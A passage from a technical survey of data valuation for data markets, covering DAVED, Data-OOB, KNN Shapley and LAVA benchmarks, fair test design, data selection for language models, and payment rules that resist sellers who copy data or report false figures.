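Inverting a 512 by 512 matrix in every round would take a lot of time. But each round only shrinks the matrix and adds a single term $x_j x_j^\top$, so a formula for rank-one updates (the Sherman–Morrison formula) gives the new inverse directly:

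$$P_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(P - \frac{\alpha\, P x_j x_j^\top P}{1-\alpha+\alpha\, x_j^\top P x_j}\right)$$

The published version omits the factor $1/(1-\alpha)$ from the second term, so implementations should use the version above. For $d$-dimensional embeddings, an update takes on the order of $d^2$ steps, compared with $d^3$ for a full inversion.

The update makes DAVED sensitive to overlap. In the example, suppose $P$ starts as the identity matrix. Each point then has a gain of 4, and the algorithm breaks the tie by taking $a$. With $\alpha = 1/2$ for simplicity, the diagonal of $P$ becomes 0.4 and 2. The gains are now 0.64 for $a$, 5.76 for $c$ and 16 for $b$. The algorithm picks $b$ next, because $a$ has already covered the first direction.

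Sellers can do most of this work themselves. Given the query embeddings and the current $P$, each seller computes the gains of its own points. The seller with the winning point then sends $\alpha$ and the point's embedding to the platform. Images and labels stay with their owners, but the buyer reveals its query embeddings, and sellers reveal the embeddings of points that the buyer may not buy.

A single-step shortcut skips the rounds and computes the gains only once, using the starting $P$. It then buys the points with the highest gains. This was faster than KNN Shapley and LAVA in the published timings, but it ignores overlap between points, as other top-score purchases do. In the example, three points tie with a score of 4, and the shortcut has no way to choose among them.

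### When the buyer has too few points

The formula can be misleading if the buyer can afford only $a$. The information matrix then has a 4 and three zeros, so it has no inverse. DAVED's derivation uses the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the part that can be inverted and leaves the rest at zero. The resulting error term is 0.25, which is better than the 0.5 for $a$ and $b$ together.

This answer is wrong because $a$ contains no information about the second coefficient. The pseudo-inverse in effect sets that coefficient to zero and ignores the resulting error. The derivation requires the least-squares estimate to be right on average, which in general holds only if the purchased points cover every direction.

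Regularization addresses this by adding a small number to each diagonal entry of the information matrix. With 0.1 added, the example gives:

| Purchase | Error term, pseudo-inverse | Error term, regularized |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.25 | 10.24 |
| $c$ | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The figure for $a$ is now high because regularization treats its second direction as almost unknown instead of perfectly known. The order is sensible again. A buyer who can afford one point should buy $c$, and one who can afford two should buy $a$ and $b$.

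DAVED can include regularization in the starting $P$, with a strength between 0 and 1. At a strength of 1, the starting $P$ does not depend on the sellers' data, so nobody has to share a summary of it. Lu, Huang and colleagues found that a strength of 0.2 to 0.6 could improve the results on hospital-stay records, drug reviews and bone-age X-rays, but they used no regularization in their other experiments. Starting with some weight on every point still gives partial protection, because the algorithm begins with every direction that any seller covers. The final purchase has no such protection. A hospital that buys 100 images with 512-dimensional embeddings leaves most directions uncovered, so the theory does not describe its error.

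### DAVED against the scoring methods

Lu, Huang and colleagues simulated 100 buyers, each with one query to predict. For each method, they trained a linear regression on the points it selected at a range of budgets, then measured the mean squared error on the buyers' queries. KNN Shapley, LAVA and most of the other methods received 100 labelled examples as a validation set. The table shows some of the results. Lower is better, and the headings give the number of points on sale.

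| Method | Synthetic, 1,000 | Bone age, 12,000 | Skin tone, 15,000 | Drug reviews, 3,500 | Hospital stays, 1,000 | Hospital stays, 35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVED | 0.37 | 785.2 | 0.67 | 9.2 | 206.7 | 171.4 |
| DAVED, single step | 0.58 | 900.2 | 0.73 | 9.0 | 277.4 | 659.9 |
| Data-OOB | 1.24 | 1020.3 | 1.35 | 10.0 | 169.7 | 215.6 |
| KNN Shapley | 1.55 | 1387.0 | 1.82 | 19.0 | 175.7 | 229.6 |
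| LAVA | 1.47 | 1867.5 | 1.45 | 17.4 | 190.9 | 417.3 |
| Random | 1.38 | 1309.1 | 1.49 | 21.4 | 301.0 | 283.7 |

DAVED performed clearly best on the synthetic data, on X-rays for estimating bone age (the RSNA dataset) and on skin photographs (Fitzpatrick17K). On drug reviews (DrugLib), it also came first, but only narrowly ahead of Data-OOB. Even the best results can be poor. On bone age, DAVED's mean squared error of 785 means a typical error of about 28 months, compared with 36 months for random purchases.

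On the smaller set of hospital-stay records (MIMIC), Data-OOB, KNN Shapley and LAVA all beat DAVED. With 35,000 records to choose from, DAVED was best, but its single-step version had more than twice the error of random selection. The yes/no columns for a category such as marital status always add up to one, so the information matrix has no exact inverse. This may explain part of the error, because the single-step version depends entirely on the inverse it starts with. Regularization would probably have helped.

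The comparison also gave DAVED an advantage that has little to do with its formula, because only DAVED used the query itself to choose data. The other methods used labelled examples from the same source as the queries, or no examples at all, and chose points that should be useful to buyers in general. Predicting one child's bone age usually works better with X-rays that resemble that child's. A fairer comparison would include a method that simply buys the points closest to the query, which the published one does not.

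Some evidence from language models suggests that DAVED's general approach would beat picking the nearest neighbours. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024) studies how to choose examples for fine-tuning a model for a single prompt. Its method, SIFT, chooses examples that reduce uncertainty about the response, much as DAVED does. SIFT consistently did better than picking the nearest neighbours, which tended to select the same information repeatedly.

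Data-OOB came second to DAVED on several datasets without using any query or validation examples. Kwon and Zou (2023) base *Data-OOB* on bagging, which trains many small models, each on a random sample of the data drawn with replacement. Each sample misses about 37% of the points. A point's value is the average score, on that point, of the models that did not train on it. With 800 decision trees, about 290 will not have trained on a given X-ray. If 261 of those classify it correctly, its value is 0.9.

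A high value means that the other data predicts the point's label well, so Data-OOB is good at finding wrong labels. It is also fast, because it trains once and reuses the same trees for every point. Kwon and Zou valued a million points with 100 features in under 2.25 hours on a single processor. With 100,000 points and 10 features, the method was 54 times as fast as KNN Shapley, which has to sort all the training points for each validation example. The gap would be smaller for the hospital, which has only 100 query images.

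The drawback is that the values are the same for every buyer. A seller's knee X-rays would score highly if they were clearly labelled, even for a buyer who wants chest X-rays, and an unusual case of pneumonia would score badly because few other images resemble it. This matters less when buyers and sellers have similar data, as in the hospital-stay test. Data-OOB may have done best there because a few extremely long stays can ruin a regression based on ten records or fewer. Data-OOB gives such records low values, while DAVED doesn't use the labels.

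Another test gave points different prices and added noise to their labels, with less noise for more expensive points. DAVED had the lowest error on the synthetic data, hospital stays and bone age, and was close behind its single-step version on skin tone. On drug reviews, both the single-step version and Data-OOB had lower errors than DAVED. The single-step version was again erratic. On synthetic data with steeply rising prices, its error was 251.5, compared with 77.7 for random selection and 0.2 for the full algorithm.

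### Buying labels and buying bundles

Since DAVED chooses points without their labels, a market could sell labels separately. A buyer would look at the unlabelled inputs and pay only for the labels that would improve its model most, a strategy known as active learning. *How to Purchase Labels?* (2025) applies it to markets for labels, and *QueryMarket* (2026) to data that arrives as a stream. At each step in *QueryMarket*, the buyer sees a new input, a seller asks a price for its label, and the buyer must decide immediately whether to buy it from a rolling budget, with no chance to buy it later. This could suit somebody who forecasts from sensor readings, but not the hospital, which makes a single large purchase.

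Sellers may also offer data only in bundles, and the sum of the scores can understate a bundle's value as well as overstate it. Zhang, Wang and Li (2026) found in *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* that examples from different domains were often worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Methods that model only diminishing returns cannot capture this effect.

Their method, Mixture-then-Select, first decides how many examples to take from each domain, using a predictor that it fits to trial training runs. It then takes the highest-scoring examples within each domain. They tested it on 50,000 examples for fine-tuning a language model, spread over eight domains such as mathematics, code and dialogue, and measured utility as the improvement in the model's loss on held-out data:

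| Purchase | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, Mixture-then-Select | 0.694 |
| 1,000 examples, equal number from each domain | 0.666 |
| 1,000 highest-scoring examples overall | 0.603 |
| 1,000 random examples | 0.549 |
| All 50,000 examples | 0.548 |

The first three rows use the same scores, so the differences come from how each method spreads the purchase across domains. Taking equal numbers from each domain produced most of the gain over the overall top 1,000, and it needs no trial runs. Mixture-then-Select took 16.6 GPU hours in total, compared with 0.6 for the equal split.

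Zhang and colleagues also simulated a market with 15 bundles of 50 examples each, covering mathematics, code and general questions. Bundles could not be split, and a buyer could spend 15%, 20% or 25% of the total price of all the bundles. One buyer judged each domain by its separate utility, ignoring how the domains interact. As the budget rose from 15% to 25%, the utility of this buyer's purchases fell from 0.197 to 0.137, while that of the best possible purchase rose from 0.236 to 0.250. Mixture-then-Select reached 0.229 with the smallest budget and 0.249 with the largest.

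These figures are averages over only ten sets of prices, but the setting is close to the hospital's, where the bundles are whole collections. The trial runs require access to the sellers' data. With that access and only twelve sellers, a hospital can measure the interactions directly by comparing the utility of each affordable pair or trio with the sum of its members' separate utilities.

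## Checking scores against test accuracy and centralized baselines

A seller's score is only useful to the hospital if high-scoring sellers have data that trains better models. The published test closest to the hospital's problem is a benchmark in which Lu, Amiri and Raskar compared their eight summary measures with KNN Shapley and LAVA. The summary measures did better, but the benchmark doesn't show that KNN Shapley and LAVA are poor guides to sellers, because of the way it ran the two methods.

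### The benchmark

The benchmark used four sets of small medical images: blood cells, abdominal organs, colon tissue and kidney cells. For each set, Lu, Amiri and Raskar created 500 sellers with 5,000 images each. They drew each seller's class proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, so a seller might have mostly one type of blood cell or a fairly even mix. They also created ten buyers per image set, each interested in a random selection of the classes.

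For each buyer, they trained a model on every seller's images, tested it on held-out images from the same source as the buyer's query, and calculated the correlation between the sellers' scores and the test results. They then averaged the correlations over the ten buyers. They did this for three tasks:

- **Binary classification.** A logistic regression separated the buyer's classes from all the others.
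- **Multiclass classification.** A random forest told the buyer's classes apart.
- **Clustering.** The K-means algorithm grouped the images without using labels. The test result was the groups' homogeneity, which is 1 if each group contains only one class, so this task did not measure accuracy.

The table shows the correlations averaged over the four image sets.

| Score | Binary | Multiclass | Clustering |
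|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Vendi score | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Dispersion | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Difference | −0.02 | −0.17 | −0.26 |
| Cosine | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Correlation | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Overlap | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| L2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| KNN Shapley | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| LAVA | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

The published average for dispersion in clustering is 0.25, but the figures for the four image sets average 0.35, so the table uses 0.35. Volume had the highest correlation in all 12 combinations of image set and task.

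### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

Volume's correlation with accuracy in the binary task was about 0.3, so it explained about 9% of the variation in accuracy between sellers. Suppose that scores and accuracies both follow bell curves, that a model trained on an average seller's data reaches 75% accuracy, and that accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between sellers. The table shows what the hospital can expect if it buys from the highest-scoring of twelve sellers.

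| Correlation | Chance of putting two random sellers in the right order | Expected accuracy with the highest-scoring seller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 50% | 75.0% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 75.8% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 77.4% |
| 0.54 | 68% | 79.4% |
| 1 (perfect score) | 100% | 83.1% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the hospital gains 2.4 points over a random choice, out of a possible 8.1, but picks a worse-than-average seller about 31% of the time. That is a reasonable return on such a cheap query, but a correlation this low would be a weak basis for spending the whole budget on one collection.

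The correlation would also be lower among similar sellers. If the hospital has dropped the least suitable sellers and the remaining scores are half as spread out, a correlation of 0.3 falls to about 0.16. A score that helps cut 500 sellers to 20 may therefore be little help in choosing among those 20.

### The baselines did not use the buyer's query

Lu, Amiri and Raskar ran KNN Shapley and LAVA on each seller's data separately. They used 20% of a seller's images (1,000) for training and the other 80% (4,000) for validation, then averaged the resulting values to get the seller's score. They do not mention giving either method the buyer's query images, whereas the summary measures all used directions calculated from the buyer's images.

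The two averaging identities explained earlier imply that each seller's average LAVA score is zero apart from rounding errors, so the correlations should look like chance. With 500 sellers and ten independent buyers, chance would produce correlations of about $1/\sqrt{500 \times 10} = 0.014$ in either direction. The 12 published correlations for LAVA, one for each combination of image set and task, have a typical size of 0.016.

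A seller's average KNN Shapley score depends only on how well its images predict one another's labels and on the number of training images, which was the same for every seller.

This self-test should favour sellers with a narrow range of classes, whose data should be worse for most buyers. That would produce negative correlations, but the published ones are slightly positive, so the description does not fully explain them. Lu, Amiri and Raskar also do not make clear which images' values they averaged. They mention the "validation datapoints", although KNN Shapley normally gives values to training points. Both identities still apply if the two groups of images swapped roles, because all the images came from the seller.

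This account is an inference from the published description and formulas, made without rerunning the code. If it is right, the benchmark shows that KNN Shapley and LAVA rank sellers poorly when they ignore the buyer, but not how well they work when they use the buyer's query.

### Why diversity won this test

Volume beat the relevance measures in the accuracy benchmark, but the relevance measures were better in the matching experiment at finding the seller whose data came from the same source as the buyer's. The 20 sellers in the matching experiment held entirely different kinds of image, such as handwritten digits and medical scans, so a buyer mainly needed to avoid irrelevant data. In the accuracy benchmark, all 500 sellers drew from the same image set, so nearly all the data was relevant and the sellers differed mainly in which classes they covered.

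Volume is sensitive to class coverage. Suppose every pneumonia X-ray has the embedding (1, 0) and every healthy one has (0, 1). If a share $p$ of a seller's images show pneumonia, the volume of the seller's data is $\log(p(1-p))$. This is −1.39 for a seller with equal numbers of each and −3.05 for a seller with 5% pneumonia. If each has 5,000 images, the first seller has 2,500 pneumonia images and the second has 250, so the first seller's data will usually train a better classifier.

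Overlap also falls when a seller's class mix differs from the buyer's, whether the seller's data has too much variety or too little. This probably explains its correlation of only 0.02 in the binary task, where the model has to tell the buyer's classes from all the others and a good seller needs plenty of both. If the query images came only from the buyer's chosen classes, a seller with many other classes would have looked less relevant.

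The hospital's market lies between the two experiments, because all twelve sellers offer chest X-rays but differ in their patients, scanners and class mixes. Their datasets also differ in size and in how carefully they are labelled, and the accuracy benchmark varied neither. Volume does not use labels, so a correlation of 0.3 among carefully labelled datasets doesn't show how well it would do if some sellers labelled carelessly.

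### A fair test

A comparison that is fair to all the methods would give each one the same information about the buyer:

1. Create several buyers, each with 100 labelled query images and a separate test set from the same source. Create sellers who differ in the ways that real sellers do, including size and label quality.
2. Pass all the images through one embedding network and give every method the same query. Methods that do not need labels can ignore them.
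3. Put all the sellers' images into one KNN Shapley run, with the buyer's query as the reference set, and add up the values for each seller.
4. Calculate the transport distance from each seller's whole dataset to the query, and use the negative of that distance as the LAVA-based score.
5. Train the buyer's intended model on each seller's data and measure its test accuracy. The best seller's accuracy is the ceiling, which no method that chooses one seller can beat.
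6. Average the test accuracy over all sellers. This is the floor, because it is the accuracy that a buyer can expect from a random choice.
7. For each buyer, calculate the rank correlation between the scores and the test accuracies, then report the average and the spread over buyers.
8. For each buyer, subtract the accuracy of the top-ranked seller from the ceiling. This is the accuracy that the buyer loses by trusting the score.

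In step 4, the distance takes the place of averaged LAVA scores because it can differ between sellers.

The pooled values in step 3 measure what a seller's data adds to everyone's data combined, while step 5 measures how useful that data is alone. A seller with excellent data that many others also have could rank low on pooled values, yet its data could train the best single-seller model. The test should therefore include a second KNN score, the nearest-neighbour utility of each seller's data alone. If the buyer plans to buy three collections, step 5 should train on data from groups of three sellers instead of single sellers.

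The correlations in step 7 have to be computed separately for each buyer. Suppose every seller's data leads to about 90% accuracy on one buyer's task and about 60% on another's. A score that is high for every seller on the first task and low for every seller on the second would correlate strongly with accuracy when the two buyers' results are pooled, but it would not help either buyer choose a seller.

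Step 8 is necessary because two methods with the same rank correlation can lead to very different purchases. Suppose the data from five sellers leads to these accuracies:

| Seller | Test accuracy | Rank from method X | Rank from method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 2 | 2 |
| B | 83% | 1 | 3 |
| C | 76% | 4 | 1 |
| D | 70% | 3 | 4 |
| E | 62% | 5 | 5 |

Each method puts two of the ten pairs of sellers in the wrong order, so Kendall's $\tau$ is 0.6 for both. Method X leads the buyer to seller B, whose data gives a test accuracy 1 percentage point below the best choice. Method Y leads the buyer to seller C, which is 8 points below the best choice. The floor is 75%, so method Y is barely better than picking at random.

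The ceiling can be too high if the test set is small, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. With 500 equally good sellers, 500 test images and independent errors, the highest result would be about 5 points above a true accuracy of 80%. To avoid this, the tester can use half of the test images to pick the best seller and the other half to measure its accuracy.

With 500 simulated sellers, the tester can also imitate the hospital's choice by drawing twelve sellers at random, recording the accuracy lost, and repeating this thousands of times. This needs no new models. Pooled KNN Shapley scores would have to be recomputed for each draw, because they depend on which sellers are in the pool. A run on all 500 sellers covers 2.5 million images and, at the speeds Jia and colleagues reported, would take about an hour per buyer with 100 query images.

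Centralized methods need pooled data that sellers may refuse to share, so a private method can be useful even if it performs worse. Alipour and Amiri treat centralized methods as upper-bound references rather than options a buyer could use. A buyer can then measure how much of the gap between random choice and the best centralized method the private method closes.

### The same software with a proper query set

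Lu, Amiri and Raskar ran KNN Shapley and LAVA with OpenDataVal, a public package for comparing valuation methods. In *OpenDataVal*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested eleven methods on nine datasets: six of numerical records, two of text and one of images. In each test, they scored 1,000 training points using a reference set of 100 validation examples from the same source, and kept a separate test set of 3,000 examples, or 500 for text.

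Two of the four kinds of test damaged 5% to 20% of the training points, by changing labels or adding random noise to the features, and checked whether the damaged points scored low. The other two gave 20% of the points wrong labels and trained logistic regression models on different parts of the data. One removed the highest-scoring points first, so a good scoring method should make accuracy fall quickly. The other started with the lowest-scoring points and added higher-scoring ones, so a good method should keep accuracy low for as long as possible.

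The table shows how some of the methods compared with random scores.

| Method | Finding wrong labels | Finding noisy features | Removing the best points | Adding the worst points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN Shapley | Better | Better | Much better | Much better |
| Data Shapley | Better | Better | Much better | Much better |
| LAVA | No better | Much better | Better | Better |
| Data-OOB | Much better | Better | No better | Much better |
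| Leave-one-out | No better | No better | Better | Better |

No method was best at everything. Data-OOB was best at finding wrong labels. On one physics dataset with 20% wrong labels, it had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for KNN Shapley and 0.29 for random scores. F1 combines the share of flagged points that are mislabeled with the share of mislabeled points that the method flags. But when Jiang and colleagues removed the points that Data-OOB rated highest, accuracy often fell less than when they removed random points. So a method that is good at finding bad data can still be poor at finding the most useful data.

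Jiang and colleagues found that KNN Shapley was among the best methods at identifying useful points and one of the two fastest. This supports the view that it did poorly in the medical image benchmark because the buyer's query was missing. The evidence is indirect, because they scored single points from one source, whereas a buyer has to rank whole sellers.

In Jiang and colleagues' tests, LAVA was the best method at finding noisy features but did no better than random at finding wrong labels, though Just and colleagues had found it the best at that task. Jiang and colleagues suggest that LAVA's default transport cost is more sensitive to features than to labels. The number of validation examples probably matters too, since Just and colleagues had 100 times as many. A hospital with 100 X-rays would probably get results closer to those of Jiang and colleagues.

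### Sellers who differ only in label quality

*Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference* tested whole sources of data against a shared labelled reference set of 1,000 images. It split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 among five simulated annotators. The first labelled everything correctly, and the others had error rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

The study's method, GBV, trains a small network for each annotator on 1,000 of their images and estimates how well that network suits the reference set. It then turns the five estimates into weights that determine how much each annotator's data counts when the buyer trains the final model. The correlation between the weights and the test accuracy of the annotators' networks was 0.99. It was also 0.99 for the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance that Xu and colleagues use to compare previews. On photographs of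 200 bird species, with three annotators, the correlations were 0.98 for GBV and 0.93 for MMD.

These correlations are far higher than 0.3, but the test was much easier because there were only a few sources, which differed only in their error rates, and those rates were far apart. GBV also had an advantage, because its scores came from the same networks whose accuracy they were used to predict. GBV is close to training a model for each seller and checking it on the query. Without labels on the CIFAR-10 reference set, the correlations fell to 0.83 for GBV and 0.76 for MMD.

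The study included LAVA as a baseline and may have made the same mistake as the medical-image benchmark. It averaged LAVA's scores for each annotator and passed the averages through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into weights that sum to one. If it ran LAVA separately for each annotator, all five averages were zero and the softmax gave each annotator a weight of 20%. The study does not state whether it did, but it reports LAVA's running time per annotator, which suggests separate runs.

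The final accuracies fit this explanation. The model reached 74.7% with LAVA's weights and 74.4% with equal weights, a difference well within the standard errors. The study itself attributes the weak result to LAVA valuing single points instead of distributions.

MMD reached 76.0% and GBV 77.9%, although their correlations with accuracy were the same. When the buyer uses scores as training weights, the scores must therefore rank the sources well and also differ enough to favour the better ones strongly. If the scores are close together, the softmax makes the weights nearly equal.

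### Tests with few sellers

The medical benchmark simulates 500 sellers, but most other tests have between three and ten. Correlations from so few sellers can be misleading. If two rankings of $n$ sellers are unrelated, their correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.5 for five sellers and about 0.3 for twelve.

Results can be very unstable, as in the plaintext tests of SecDVA, the secure scoring method of Wang and colleagues. In one group of tests, the buyer wanted one style of picture (photographs, art paintings, cartoons or sketches), and the sellers offered the other three. Each of those three styles was represented by two random samples, so each correlation covered six datasets but only three distinct styles. A baseline that measures distances between tasks correlated at 0.97 with the team's measure of true value when the buyer wanted art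 paintings, but at −0.81 when the buyer wanted cartoons. One-run Data Shapley ranged from 0.88 for sketches to −0.61 for cartoons.

SecDVA was much steadier, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.93 in these tests. The baselines may have failed because of real weaknesses, such as trouble with a change of style, or just because there were few sellers. A buyer who saw only the art-painting result would have trusted a method that ranked the sellers in nearly the opposite of the right order for cartoons.

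The hospital should therefore not judge a method by one trial with twelve mock sellers, where a correlation of 0.5 could easily be luck. If it repeats the trial with 20 independent sets of buyers and sellers, the standard deviation falls from 0.3 for a single trial to about 0.07 for the average correlation. Resampling the same twelve collections instead would make the result look more certain than it is.

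### Evidence from text

Most of the tests so far used images, but several recent studies cover text, where embeddings and models work differently. Alipour and Amiri simulated nine text sellers, each with a public dataset of reviews, paraphrases or questions and answers. Their method, DMVM, does not need access to the sellers' data. Each seller fine-tunes a copy of the same small language model on its own data. Adding together the parameter changes from any group of sellers gives a merged model that roughly imitates one trained on the group's combined data. The buyer tests the merged models on its own validation sets and calculates the sellers' Shapley values from the results.

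Kendall's $\tau$ between DMVM's ranking and the ranking by exact seller-level Shapley value was 0.75 for the nine text sellers and 0.78 for nine image sellers. DU-Shapley, which needs the sellers' actual data, did slightly worse on text and somewhat better on images, so a private method can come close to a centralized one. These results show how well each method approximates the exact Shapley ranking, not how often it finds the best single seller.

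A study can also make a method look too good by choosing an easy reference. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) ranked five synthetic text sources, including technical documentation, repetitive boilerplate and noisy text. A score based on estimated training gain had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.20 for the number of documents and 0.00 for the number of tokens (word fragments). With five sources, a correlation of 0.90 means that the two rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent sources. However, the reference ranking also came from an estimated gain instead of a full training run, so the agreement is not strong evidence that the score predicts real performance.

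Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models*, cite stronger evidence from an earlier study, in which scores that estimate a training example's influence from the model's gradients correlated highly with the value measured by retraining the model.

Zeng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training*, ran a test closer to a real purchase. Their buyer wants to improve a language model in one language and can add training data in others. For Danish, they trained the model with each of the 56 possible trios of eight other languages and measured how much each trio reduced its error on Danish text. They then compared these results with four scores calculated without training on the trios.

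The simplest score measures alignment. It compares the direction in which each dataset would change the model's parameters with the direction in which the buyer's own data would change them. But two datasets can both align well with the buyer's data and still be redundant. The corrected score for a group $S$ subtracts a penalty for this:

$$\sum_{i \in S} g_i \cdot g_{\text{buyer}} \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j \in S} g_i \cdot g_j$$

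Here $g_i$ is the change from dataset $i$, and $g_{\text{buyer}}$ is the change from the buyer's data. In an example from the study, $g_{\text{buyer}} = (1, 1)$, $g_1 = g_2 = (1, 0.1)$ and $g_3 = (0, 1)$. Alignment alone gives 2.2 for datasets 1 and 2 together and 2.1 for datasets 1 and 3, so a buyer would choose datasets 1 and 2, whose changes are identical. With the penalty, the scores become 0.18 and about 1.0, so the buyer chooses datasets 1 and 3.

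The table shows how well the scores performed on the 56 trios. The change $g_i$ was either a single gradient step or the total change after many fine-tuning steps.

| Score | Rank correlation with the real improvement | Trios in the top ten of both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | −0.17 | 0 |
| Single step, with penalty | −0.13 | 2 |
| Many steps | 0.18 | 2 |
| Many steps, with penalty | 0.40 | 4 |

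Two random rankings would share about 1.8 trios in their top tens, so only the last score was clearly better than chance. It was also the only one with a statistically significant positive correlation. Even so, six of its top ten trios were not among the ten best.

Zeng and colleagues also compared their method with random selection, and the gaps were often small. On a Danish knowledge test, the best result was 46.24% from any method and 46.15% from random selection. The choice of extra languages hardly mattered there, so even a perfect ranking would have helped little.

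The choice mattered more for mathematics problems in Thai. Averaged over purchases of one to five languages, random selection gave 34.6% correct answers and single-step alignment gave 34.7%. Adding the penalty raised the average to 37.9%. The individual results move in steps of 0.4 percentage points, as they would on a test of 250 questions, so each has a standard error of about 3 points. The 3.3-point gain over random selection is therefore promising but not conclusive.

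## Sellers who inflate their scores, and why a score is not a price

Researchers simulated the sellers in those accuracy tests, so nobody had a reason to cheat. Real sellers earn more if they score higher, and they can copy images, open several accounts or report false statistics to raise a score without improving their data. If the score also sets the payment, they may gain by lying about their costs.

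### Copied images

A seller with 1,000 X-rays can copy them and claim to have 10,000. Lu, Amiri and Raskar tested how such copying affects their eight summary measures. They gave each seller 10,000 images from the same source as the buyer's, then replaced more and more of them with copies of the rest. Volume fell as the share of copies grew. The other seven measures hardly changed until the copying became extreme, for example with 50 different images repeated 200 times each.

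Volume fell because the software first sorts the embeddings into small cells, a step meant to stop copies from counting as new data. The other measures depend mostly on averages, which stay the same if every image appears ten times. Copying therefore doesn't raise a seller's relevance, but moderate copying doesn't lower it. The hospital should also compare volume, and should base any price per image on the number of distinct images.

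Submitting copies raises a seller's score when that score is the sum of its data points' values. In the earlier example of sellers P and Q, P could raise its total from 0.1 to 0.5 by submitting its only image nine times.

### False statistics and false queries

A seller that calculates its own summary statistics can report false ones to raise its score. To look relevant, it would report figures close to the hospital's, so the hospital should keep its figures secret. Secrecy doesn't protect the diversity measures, however, because a seller can claim a high volume without knowing the hospital's figures.

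Lu, Amiri and Raskar suggest that the buyer also send false queries, with directions calculated from irrelevant data or chosen at random. An honest seller of chest X-rays should score higher on the real query than on one made from photographs of clothing. The buyer can then discount the scores of a seller who scores well on every query.

The test used 20 image datasets, so each real query competed with 19 false ones. The score on the real query was divided by a high or middling score from the false ones. At the 75% threshold, for example, three quarters of the false queries score no higher than the divisor.

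| Measure | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 2.88 | 2.02 | 1.64 |
| Cosine | 2.97 | 1.57 | 1.25 |
| Correlation | 2.83 | 1.53 | 1.18 |
| L2 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Vendi score | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.64 |
| Dispersion | 1.91 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| Volume | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.24 |
| Difference | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A ratio below 1 means that the real query scored lower than the divisor. L2's ratio of 0.93 therefore implies that at least a quarter of the false queries beat the real one, so L2 is of little use for this check. The ratios fall as the threshold rises, which suggests that the L2 scores are not negative. Some doubt remains because the published L2 score is a negative distance, and dividing two negative numbers would reverse the ratio's meaning. Even if the figures are plain distances, L2 barely separates real from false queries, because its ratio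 is so close to 1. The low ratios for difference are expected, since that measure is lowest when buyer and seller match.

All the sellers in this test answered honestly, and some forms of cheating would pass it. A seller who multiplied every answer by ten would raise its dispersion tenfold on both real and false queries, so the ratio would not change. A seller with real chest X-rays could also run the test on its own data, guess that the highest-scoring query is the real one, and inflate only that answer. False queries made from similar images, such as X-rays of other body parts, would make guessing harder. Secure computation on data that the seller has committed to in advance is a stronger defence, because the seller never reports a number.

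Exaggeration is also a problem when several parties train a model together. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) finds that existing linear valuation methods are vulnerable to participants who overstate the value of their data, and proposes a variant, Truth-Shapley, that resists the attack.

### Payments that resist copying

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, designed a market in which sellers offer features, such as a shop's minute-by-minute count of visitors, and a buyer pays for the improvement in its forecasts. If two sellers, A and B, offer the same feature, each has a Shapley value of half the revenue. If A then adds a copy under another name, each of the three identical features gets a third, so A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3, although the forecasts are no better.

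Agarwal and colleagues call a payment rule robust to replication if a seller and its copies together get no more than the seller would have got without copying. Their remedy reduces the payment for a feature more the more similar it is to the other features on sale. The table shows what happens if the payment halves for each identical feature, and also includes the Banzhaf value.

| Copies A adds | Shapley: A, B | Shapley with penalty: A, B | Banzhaf: A, B |
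|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/12 | 1/2, 1/4 |
| 2 | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/32, 1/32 | 3/8, 1/8 |

With the penalty, A loses money by copying. But half the revenue goes to nobody even when both sellers are honest, and A's copying can hurt B more than it hurts A. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023) make both objections in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*. Their rule changes how the market estimates a model's performance without a given feature. The usual approach fills in the missing feature with values predicted from the remaining features, so a feature can earn credit just for being correlated with another. Their rule removes that credit, and they prove that it eliminates the gain from copying while still paying out all the revenue. They developed it for regression and tested it on wind power forecasts. It doesn't directly fit the hospital's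 market, where sellers offer data on more patients instead of more facts about the same patients.

*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) gives a rule of thumb that values with more weight on medium and large groups tend to resist copying better. The Banzhaf column fits it, since A's first copy earns it nothing and its second costs it money. However, Banzhaf values generally don't add up to the revenue. If the market rescales them so that they do, A gets 2/3 after one copy and 3/4 after two, the same as with the Shapley value. Lee and colleagues also point out that the Banzhaf value does not stop a seller with no data of its own from copying somebody else's. In the example, such a seller would collect 1/4.

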